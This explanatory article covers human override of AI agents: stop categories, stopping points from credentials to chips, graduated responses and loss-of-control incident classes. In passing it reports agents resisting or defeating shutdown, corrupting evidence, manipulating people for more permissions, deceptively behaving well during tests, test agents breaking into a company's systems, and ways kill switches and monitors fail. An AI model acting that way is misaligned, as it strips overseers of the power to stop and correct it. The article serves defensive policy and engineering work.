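# Human override and graduated response for highly capable AI systems

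## What overriding an AI system involves

Human override of an AI system is a decision by a person that replaces, restricts or ends what the system is doing. Examples include an engineer cancelling a program before it deletes a database and a government ordering a company to withdraw a model from its customers. Work on override draws on machine safety, computer security, administrative law and machine learning, which do not share a vocabulary.

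Override matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, accounts or code with limited human involvement. Some agents only propose a step and wait for a person to approve it. Others run continuously, and a person can only interrupt them. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) contrasts a chatbot that misinforms its user by inventing a fact with an agent that misremembers a file path and deletes the wrong file.

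An AI agent is interruptible if people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and if it cannot tamper with their means of doing so. Redirecting the agent changes its course without abandoning the task, and reversing its actions undoes effects they have already had on the outside world. A graduated response is a prepared set of measures of increasing severity, from which the people in charge choose the least disruptive one that will work. These range from mild measures, such as slowing the agent down, to full shutdown.

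An action is reversible to the extent that its effects can be undone. A bank that notices a fraudulent transfer in time can usually take the money back, but unwinding a completed share sale is slow, costly and incomplete. The harder an action is to reverse, the earlier an override has to come. Civilian control, a term from military affairs, means that accountable civil authorities have the final say over the armed forces. Extending the idea to the most powerful AI systems, where private companies as well as generals are rivals for that final say, is newer and less settled.

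### The model and the running program

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an email. The model, which only produces text, writes a request to send it. The email is sent only when an ordinary program running on the computer reads that request and passes it to the mail account, whose password the program holds.

Perez concludes that conventional measures will halt the program that executes a model's output, whatever the model produces, because that program is conventional software. A command to disable the model's own shutdown has no effect until the program executes it. An operator can revoke a credential (a password or digital key), close an account or cut a connection.

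A deployed AI system usually consists of several programs: one that runs the model, connectors through which the model calls its tools, and the services those connectors reach. Different companies may run them, and revoking the agent's email password leaves its database connection open. If the system lets the agent create accounts or edit its own access rules, the agent can use those permissions to undo a revocation. Stopping the agent therefore requires controls that it cannot alter, disable or get around. A prompt telling the model to accept shutdown is not such a control, because it is only more input to the model and does not limit what the programs can do.

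### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often promise "human oversight" where a reader might expect the power to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. It defines control as operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits, closed test environments and shutdown procedures. Oversight either takes place after the fact or is a matter of policy and governance, and includes audits, incident reports, liability and appeals against automated decisions. It finds failures, repairs them or gives firms a reason to avoid future ones.

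Some oversight prevents harm, but only through control. An anomaly detector can alert a person to an agent's strange behaviour, and the alert is useful if that person can stop the agent. An organisation with excellent logs and no way to interrupt the agent has oversight without control. Whether something counts as oversight or control also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, which a manager can describe as one system with a control inside it or as two systems, one overseeing the other. They ask managers to state which description they are using, since the choice affects how people run the line.

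Override is a form of control, which requires time, knowledge and skills, according to John McDermid, an engineer writing in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). The knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system. A judge who receives a sentencing recommendation can compare it with case law, but someone whose only information is the system's output may end up clicking "OK" each time. Skills fade with disuse, and some systems, such as an engine's fuel injection, act too fast for anyone to step in.

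When people cannot act in time, McDermid offers two substitutes. An automated off switch halts the system when it leaves a defined range, as stock markets do when they suspend trading in a share. If halting at once would be dangerous, the system has to keep working until it reaches a state of minimum risk. A self-driving car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. People still exercise control in these cases, but earlier, when they decide whether to deploy a system based on its automatic stop.

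Perez goes further and argues that oversight is the wrong starting point for a law of stopping, because it requires a human, who is often the weakest part of the system. Certified flight-control systems already take authority away from pilots in some situations. Perez disagrees with Manheim and Homewood less than it seems, since they would class such a mechanism as technical control and also put little trust in a person who must watch a process that rarely needs intervention.

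### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez compares four technologies to show how stopping changes as systems grow more complicated. The escalator is the simple case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is generally safe. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston walked past a man whose clothing was strangling him at the foot of an escalator, and nobody pressed the button for more than twenty minutes. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority had once made the mistake of deliberately keeping its buttons inconspicuous, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

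Suddenly stopping a process plant, such as a refinery or reactor, can be dangerous because the plant holds material under heat and pressure, and the halt can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a set order, and automatic equipment does the same when a measured value crosses a threshold. Either safeguard can fail. At DuPont's La Porte site in Texas in 2014, control room staff misread the alarms, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers.

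Railways add the problem of coordination. Trains share track, so stopping one changes what is safe for the train behind. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Passengers and drivers also share the authority to stop a train. On current carriages, a passenger who pulls the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations the alarm only alerts the driver, who decides whether to carry on to a place where people can get out. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and it worked, but nobody told them so. They saw little response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

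An AI agent presents all these difficulties at once. Its activity runs across a model, tools, cloud services, the company that deploys it and other downstream systems, so halting it in one place can leave it running in another. An abrupt halt also leaves things unresolved, such as scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. Unlike a train or a reactor, a capable agent can also model the mechanism meant to halt it, act to defeat that mechanism, and corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to halt it. This last difficulty is the most contestable part of the comparison. Perez concedes that the experiments behind it mostly use stylised dilemmas, and that they show resistance is possible, not that it is common. But the agent's activity is spread over many places regardless of what those experiments show, and that alone probably makes a single red button inadequate.

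### Three ways to stop a machine

Machinery engineers have names for the difference between an abrupt stop and an orderly one. They come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines (IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016) in its current edition), which has three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest without control.
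- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

An emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through robots and other machines. The standard makes exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the equipment monitors the standstill.

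The category matters for a walking robot because without power it falls, possibly onto somebody. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell in which a light curtain or an emergency button triggers a command for a humanoid robot to stand still and balance (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026). The robot may not move again until an operator acknowledges a reset. They could assess the safety chain with established methods up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller. They could not certify the robot's own response, because a balanced standstill depends on the robot's balancing software continuing to work.

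IEC 60204-1 does not cover software agents, but the distinction applies by analogy. An operator can kill an agent's process and revoke its credentials immediately, let the agent finish or undo its current transaction before revoking its credentials, or suspend it with its access and working memory intact. Suspension makes it easy to resume the agent and to see what it was doing, but leaves its access live.

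Taking away a system's authority is also different from halting it, though the two can be confused. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for continuous compliance, treats them as separate actions and treats stopping as a risk decision, just like continuing. A robot that loses its permission to operate while lifting a patient still has to put the patient down. The difference is smaller in software, where revoking a credential withdraws authority and blocks the action in one step. But a half-finished transfer between two accounts still has to be completed or reversed, much as the patient has to be put down.

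### Four questions for any design

Anyone designing a way to stop a system has to decide what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Perez applies these questions to all four technologies.

| | Escalator | Process plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once | A running process, in stages | A train, in coordination with others | Parts of the system; effects elsewhere persist |
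| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also act on it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A visible danger | Thresholds in standards and licences | Signals in the rule book for each role | Largely the firm's own judgement, which the agent may corrupt |
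| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and regulators' | Passengers' and staff's | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

Authority is different from knowledge, though the two are easily confused. A refinery worker who smells gas may know more at that moment than anyone else on the site, yet have no right to shut anything down. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

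Perez also applied the questions to some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories coded each incident independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no stop occurred. Where a stop had been possible, incidents involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked clear legal authority, while those involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical means. A database of harms will tend to miss the stops that came in time, so the 80 per cent does not estimate how often overrides fail in general. The contrast between missing authority and missing means is more useful to a designer, although it rests on language models' judgements about what somebody could have done.

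### From 2016 to 2026

The 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, helped establish research on the problem in AI. It showed that a learning system can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can be made safe in this respect. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button or something similar and bring it to a safe state. The Act does not specify who may order the halt or what evidence they need.

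In the same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that defined a "full shutdown" and would have required AI developers to be able to carry one out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Legal duties to maintain a shutdown capability remain rare. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

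These gaps led to practical disputes in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, and fully on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter that blocked the bypass. The parties disagreed about who should decide, on what evidence, and whose assessment of the models should prevail, but nobody doubted that Anthropic could cut off access, although only for all users at once.

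In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress the same month. Perez, writing in early October, found no American law specific to AI that authorizes halting a running system. The June order had relied on export controls.

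## Finding every point where the system can be stopped

Designing an override starts with listing every point where someone can interrupt the system and who controls it. Several companies usually run parts of an AI service, so no one person is likely to know every point. An operator without a written list will discover which points it missed during an incident.

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, sets out a scheme for identifying the points where an AI system can be stopped. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it in November 2026. The scheme describes each stopping point by its level, its owner and the actions available there. The level is the part of the technology where the stop takes place, such as the hardware or the network. The owner is whoever has the technical means to carry out the stop,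 which may be a different company from the one that built the AI system. Actions at every level range from narrow to broad, and broader ones usually do more damage to bystanders. A network operator can block a single address temporarily or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The right action depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block their address or withdraw their access. An agent that has left its test environment without the operator's knowledge may require several broad actions by different owners. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want whoever orders a stop to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, how to reach the owner, and how to check that the action worked.

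### From the model service to the network

The company that hosts the model controls the model service and can reject one customer's requests or withdraw the model from everyone. New requests then fail within seconds or minutes, but the program using the model, which engineers call the harness, keeps running. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that a harness cut off from OpenAI's models can switch to Anthropic's, then to other American ones, then to a Chinese one. Cutting off the model reliably stops the program only if it has no other model to call.

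The company that deploys the agent usually controls the running program. It can end one session or every copy, generally in seconds, although many cloud platforms automatically restart a program that stops unless the operator also changes the number of copies that should run. Nguyen is pessimistic about this layer too, because a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet. He thinks only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. This is true of a program whose location nobody knows, but a company can find an agent it launched itself if it kept a record.

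After the program stops, work it has already handed to other services continues. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction, which may go through after the agent that sent it has stopped. The problem can seem to be over because a dashboard shows no activity, while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

Whoever issues an agent's credentials or runs its tools, which may be the deployer's security team or an outside firm, can revoke one key or disable the agent's whole identity. If the tool checks with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect at the next request. Many systems instead issue a signed token that the tool accepts until it expires, perhaps an hour later. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session,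 an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

The service that registers users can suspend one account or all of them, usually within minutes, but only as precisely as its records allow. Anthropic's records were not precise enough for the June 2026 order on foreign nationals, which covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Suspending a person's account may leave scheduled jobs running under the agent's own identity. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, favours giving each agent a separate identity from the person who launched it. An operator can then suspend the agent without locking out that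 person.

The deployer, its cloud provider and its internet provider each control part of the network. A block on one address or on all outgoing traffic takes effect in seconds or minutes, but on some platforms a new rule doesn't close connections that are already open. The agent keeps running after a block and can still act on anything on its side of it. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance that recommends denying network access by default and permitting only the connections an agent needs, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The strictest of the guidance's four levels allows no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. The NCSC also warns that an emergency stop may have to cut the link between the agent and the infrastructure running its model, Gulf News reported. At the strictest level, the agent and that infrastructure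 are on the same side of the block, so the operator needs a separate way to cut the link between them.

### Data-centre power and today's chips

The data centre's operator controls the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging particular servers or chips, and unplugging the whole site from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders could check either with cameras, inspections or measurements of the power draw. Unplugging the whole site also stops any important computing unrelated to AI, so the paper advises against housing such computing with AI.

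Cutting the power to a data centre takes effect almost at once, but only at that site. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that AI companies spread their services over many data centres, with backup systems meant to preserve the work during an outage. Unless the operators also prevent the work from moving, another site may take it over.

The same operators can use ordinary management software to take individual chips or groups of chips out of service. This is quick, but the work may again move to other chips. It also requires the operator's cooperation, which a government trying to stop smuggled or stolen chips cannot count on. Most proposals for switches inside the chip are meant to address this problem.

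### Building the switch into the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed operating licences for data-centre chips. Each chip would contain a security module that checks for up-to-date firmware (the chip's built-in software) and, where the rules require one, a valid licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, and the module would block the chip without it. Many of the parts already exist. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple verify software, and Google uses such features to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised chips in its data centres. But designers generally did not intend these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough.

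A single module gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces it with thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as a deadman's switch: without recent authorization, it stops. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip that is offline in an unknown place. It works in four steps:

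1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
2. If the authorizer approves, it uses a private key, which never leaves its own premises, to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to a counter, the usage allowance.
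4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls. The allowance also starts from zero whenever the chip powers on.

The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. Petrie estimates the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, though these assumptions give about 10⁻²⁶. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip.

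In case someone breaks the cryptography, Petrie would add blocks that don't rely on it. One design stores 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and each licence has to reproduce 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After five years and about a hundred licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. That would take around 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year at one second each.

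Petrie's design is too slow for emergencies. Licences should last for days so that chips keep working through network failures, and a chip works until its allowance runs out. The allowance is measured in operations, not hours, so an owner could stretch it by running the chip slowly. An operator who needs to stop an agent within a minute has to do it through the software or the power supply.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones that bear most directly on stopping a system spread across the whole scale:

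| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Suspending a customer's cloud access | Deployable now |
| Export controls on chips | Deployable now |
| Outside limits on the size of a cluster of chips | Near-term |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Disabling chips remotely | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically | Speculative |

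An intermediate option, which Ansari takes from a RAND study, is to cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a similar feature. This does not stop computation completely, since 10,000 chips at 1 per cent still do the work of 100 at full performance.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. Measuring power use is less of a threat to Petrie's main design, which stores no secret on the chip for attackers to extract. Disturbing the voltage could make a block skip its check, although an attacker would have to succeed against most of the blocks on every chip. Ansari would accept imperfect security if evading the control costs companies and criminal groups more than complying, and if a state that tampers with its chips leaves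 evidence for inspectors.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that new chips would take four years after development to become sufficiently widespread, so broad coverage would come five and a half to eight years after a serious start. Chips already in use would remain outside the scheme. Some controls on running models need not wait for the new chips. *Beyond Training* (2026), a similar taxonomy for the stage when people use a model, matches twelve of its twenty mechanisms to hardware mechanisms, but only three of those twelve build on the hardware.

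### The switch as a target

Whoever takes over a central switch can use it too. Petrie considers one attacker who steals the private keys and issues unlimited licences, and another who destroys every copy of the keys and permanently disables the chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds the possibility that a misaligned AI uses the infrastructure to shut down other AI systems.

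Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum, in which several parties have to sign each licence. Requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but easier to block. If *n* parties hold keys and *k* must sign, a thief needs *k* keys to forge a licence, while a saboteur has to disable only *n* − *k* + 1 to block all licences. With five parties and three required signatures, the thief must steal three keys and the saboteur must disable three. If all five must sign, the thief needs every key, but one lost key or one refusal eventually stops every chip. Importing countries may object to any version in which a few chip-producing states hold the keys, and Ansari regards this political problem as the main obstacle to remote disablement.

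Ordinary software has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An administrator's account that can halt every agent in a company can also halt the company's business. If the account can stop agents but can't read data or grant access, that limits what an intruder gains. Agents should have no access to the account.

### Why a system may be hard to unplug

British Foreign Office officials asked the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. In the resulting essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut names six properties that make a system harder to shut down:

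- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people do not notice its power or its harmful aims until too late.
- Robustness: it has no single point of failure, so it survives the loss of any one part.
- Dependence: people rely on it and resist its removal.
- Defence: it can use cyberattacks, propaganda, legal protection or weapons against attempts to disable it.
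- Expansionism: it copies itself or acquires more resources.

Any one of the six properties, if strong enough, may make a system hard to stop. An inventory of stopping points helps most with robustness, which engineers build in because customers want services that survive failures. Each backup is another stopping point to find. Sourbut saw no clear remedy for robustness, but an operator who controls the backups can at least list them and turn off automatic switching during an emergency. An inventory does little against rapidity, because even if the list is complete, the people on it may be too slow. Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble soonest, partly through emotional attachment to AI systems.

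Copies of a model limit every method of stopping it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Ansari notes that once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall or patch the copies. Users can also strip out the information that shows where a copy came from. The developer can still close its own service, but whoever runs a copy controls it. If that person rents chips, the cloud provider can suspend the account. If they own the machine, a remote shutdown requires access to it and an owner who does not disable the mechanism, according to Mondaq. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI already runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

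For a model with open weights, the developer's last effective stopping point is the decision to publish. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses even that stopping point. Barnett and Scher leave open how far models can spread before a general off switch becomes infeasible. Training may also spread across many locations. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on several continents, over ordinary internet connections. Such decentralised training can leave a regulator with no single point to target. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most capable ones.

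### Limiting permissions in advance

Nobody has to revoke a credential that the agent never received. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes this the centre of its near-term advice. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues that methods of measuring what models can do, and what they tend to do, are too immature to support systematic rules. It therefore recommends controlling what surrounds the model, under three headings:

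- Deployment context is the environment and purpose of the system. The deployer decides whether the stakes are high, as in a power grid or a military system, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
- Affordances are the things the system is able to do, such as sending email. The deployer asks whether the task needs each one and what harm it could enable.
- Permissions limit how the system may use an affordance. An agent with an email tool might have permission to draft messages but not to send them.

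The underlying rule is least privilege, an old principle in computer security that every program should have only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued with agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, likewise advises against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's August guidance tells organisations to start by assessing how much autonomy the system needs.

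Permissions work before anyone notices a problem, which partly makes up for slow human reactions. But an agent that must ask before each payment saves less labour. Apollo Research expects commercial and strategic pressure to widen permissions over time, and warns that advanced systems might manipulate people into granting more. If that happens, an inventory made at launch will understate what the agent can reach, so it needs a new entry for each new permission.

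### An inventory for one service

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle small claims, and the agent runs across three clouds. Cloud A runs 40 copies of the agent's program. Cloud B hosts its main model. Cloud C holds the claims database, a connector that sends payments to the bank, and a smaller open-weights model that the program switches to if cloud B doesn't respond.

| Stopping point and action | Owner | Time to effect | Gap |
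|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (B): cancel the insurer's key | Platform team | 1 minute | The program switches to the standby model |
| Standby model (C): stop its server | Platform team | 2 minutes | A developer has another copy on a laptop |
| Running program (A): stop all 40 copies | On-call engineer | 30 seconds | Cloud A restarts them unless the engineer sets the number to zero |
| Database credential (C): revoke it | Security team | Up to 60 minutes | Existing tokens work until they expire |
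| Payment connector (C): suspend it | Finance team | 5 minutes | Only the bank can recall payments already sent |
| Staff accounts: suspend one or all | IT desk | 5 minutes | Scheduled jobs run under the agent's identity |
| Network (A and C): block outgoing traffic | Network team | 2 minutes | Open connections survive, as does traffic inside each cloud |
| Chips (B and C): withdraw them from service | Cloud operators | 4 hours, by support contract | The work may move to other chips |
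| Power (all three): cut main and backup supply | Cloud operators | No agreed time | Other customers lose service; other sites may take over |

Cancelling the model key only switches the program to the standby model. Stopping the running program is faster and cuts off both models at once, but it does not stop the payments. Suppose the connector holds 120 approved payments and sends 12 a minute. Even if the engineer and the finance team both act immediately, 60 payments will be sent before the suspension takes effect at five minutes. If nobody tells the finance team, all 120 will be sent in ten minutes. The insurer could let the on-call engineer suspend the connector directly, or hold large batches for a few minutes before sending them.

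The hour-long gap in the database credential is harmless if the stopped program held the only token, but if the agent has passed a token to another program, that program can use the database for the rest of the hour. Issuing tokens that last five minutes would shrink this gap with few drawbacks. The copy on the laptop is dangerous mainly if the laptop also holds working credentials, which the insurer can check today.

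The insurer cannot operate the last two stopping points itself, and whether anyone can compel the cloud operators to act is a legal question. The insurer would need those two points if the agent had spread to machines outside its own accounts, and four hours would then be a long wait. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* (May 2026). For this fairly small service, that list includes six groups inside the insurer, three cloud companies and a bank. The insurer needs a phone number for each that someone will answer at night.

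## Building a ladder of responses, from slowing down to full shutdown

A person who knows every stopping point still has to choose which one to use first. If an organisation has prepared only a full shutdown, its staff may hesitate to use it, because it cuts off every customer and a false alarm is expensive. Milder measures let them act earlier and on weaker evidence, but a capable system may notice a mild first step and act before the next one.

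### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, brought graduated response to the most capable AI models. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. They argued that tests before release will miss some dangers, because users find new ways to build on a model afterwards and a deceptive model may behave well only during the tests. Developers therefore need ways to restrict a model that customers already use. O'Brien and colleagues sorted these into five kinds:

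- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or keep access open only for an approved list.
- Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications.
- Capability limits include filtering the model's output, shortening the text it can consider at once, and withdrawing customers' ability to retrain it.
- Use restrictions ban high-stakes applications or cut off tools such as web browsing.
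- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it, and can include a ban on its return until an independent reviewer approves.

They thought of these measures as a toolbox more than a ladder. An output filter suits a model that might reveal dangerous biological designs, while a frequency limit suits one that people use to mass-produce misinformation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents the same scheme as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine, and notes that the scheme depends on preset thresholds and continuous logging.

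Two hypothetical cases illustrate how a company might choose a response. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now work well. Some people use them to destabilise a small country's government, and others to steal chip secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months while it identifies the attackers and adds further restrictions.

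In the other case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a second company's model, which then gives out a process for making airborne rabies. The second company considers keeping access for approved customers but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it skips the partial measures and removes the model for everyone.

Removing a model can break customers' applications, drive customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to rely on them, and advised companies to include the right to restrict access in their contracts.

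### Nine rungs

A company that runs agents can combine these measures with its control over the running program and the network. Nine rungs cover most incidents, in rough order of disruption. The times are estimates for a company that has prepared each measure in advance:

| Rung | Scope | Speed | Cost | Reversibility | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | Nothing stops | Seconds to send, minutes to read | Staff time; fatigue from false alarms | Complete | Nobody answers, or harm appears without an alert |
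| Throttle | One agent, one customer or everyone | Seconds to minutes | Slower service | Complete | Harm continues at the lower rate or spreads across accounts |
| Remove a tool or capability | One function | Minutes, or up to an hour if old tokens still work | Tasks that need the function fail | High | The agent gets the same result another way |
| Restrict users | Chosen people, or all but an approved list | Minutes | Innocent users lose access | High, though some customers leave | The same pattern appears from new or approved accounts |
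| Pause, keeping state | One agent or all copies | Seconds | Work stalls and deadlines pass | High at first; falls as the saved state goes out of date | New actions appear after the pause |
| Isolate | The agent and whatever shares its side of the block | Seconds to minutes | Connected services lose the agent | High | Its credentials or traffic appear outside |
| Switch to a fallback | The whole service | Minutes if rehearsed, days if not | Lower quality or more staff | High | The fallback cannot carry the load, or has the same fault |
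| Shut down | All copies of the agent | Seconds to minutes | Unfinished work and working memory disappear | Partial | Copies restart, or queued actions still go through |
| Withdraw the model | Every product that uses it | Minutes to hours | Customers' applications break | High, unless the developer deletes the weights | Copies run elsewhere |

The order of the rungs is only approximate. Blocking one abusive customer is two rungs above slowing the service for everyone, but it does less damage. The person in charge has to choose a measure that acts on the cause, then decide how widely to apply it. If a single faulty tool is causing the harm, removing that tool is better than throttling every agent that might call it.

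An alert achieves nothing until somebody acts on it, and monitoring misses some problems. Axios reported that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. An organisation should therefore also let other evidence, such as a customer's complaint or a call from the bank, trigger a response.

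Throttling helps when harm accumulates through many small actions. The insurer's payment connector holds 120 approved payments and sends 12 a minute, so it will send them all in ten minutes. If it is throttled to one payment a minute, it will send only ten in that time, and the finance team can check the other 110. Throttling does almost nothing against an agent that can cause the harm in one action, such as deleting a database or publishing a password.

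Pausing an agent stops its work, while isolating it leaves it running behind a block, where investigators can watch how it behaves. If the operator can pause every copy, pausing is usually safer, because an isolated agent can still do damage on its side of the block.

A fallback comes before shutdown on the ladder because shutting down without one can do too much harm. For example, a hospital with no other way to set medication doses can't shut down the system that sets them without endangering patients.

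Withdrawal works only for models that the developer still hosts, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weights models from their scheme. Even when a developer can withdraw a dangerous model, doing so may delay attackers by less than a year. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that open-weights models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

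### When the operator has lost control

Most of these rungs assume that the company can still reach the machines its agent runs on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, and only precautions taken beforehand matter, such as building robots that stop unless people periodically authorize them to continue.

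For the incidents that people can still contain, he distinguishes three classes of severity:

- Class 0 calls for local measures, up to closing a single data centre.
- Class 1 calls for substantial restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or cutting networks.
- Class 2 calls for an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure across a wide area, including electricity.

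Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape. For example, trading agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, and disconnecting them from one another ends the problem. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. In an adversarial case, an AI system is working against the people trying to contain it. He recommends escalation, in which people deliberately authorize each step, at a higher level of authority each time, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

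| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, deploying other AI against it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response |
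| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating cross-border infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

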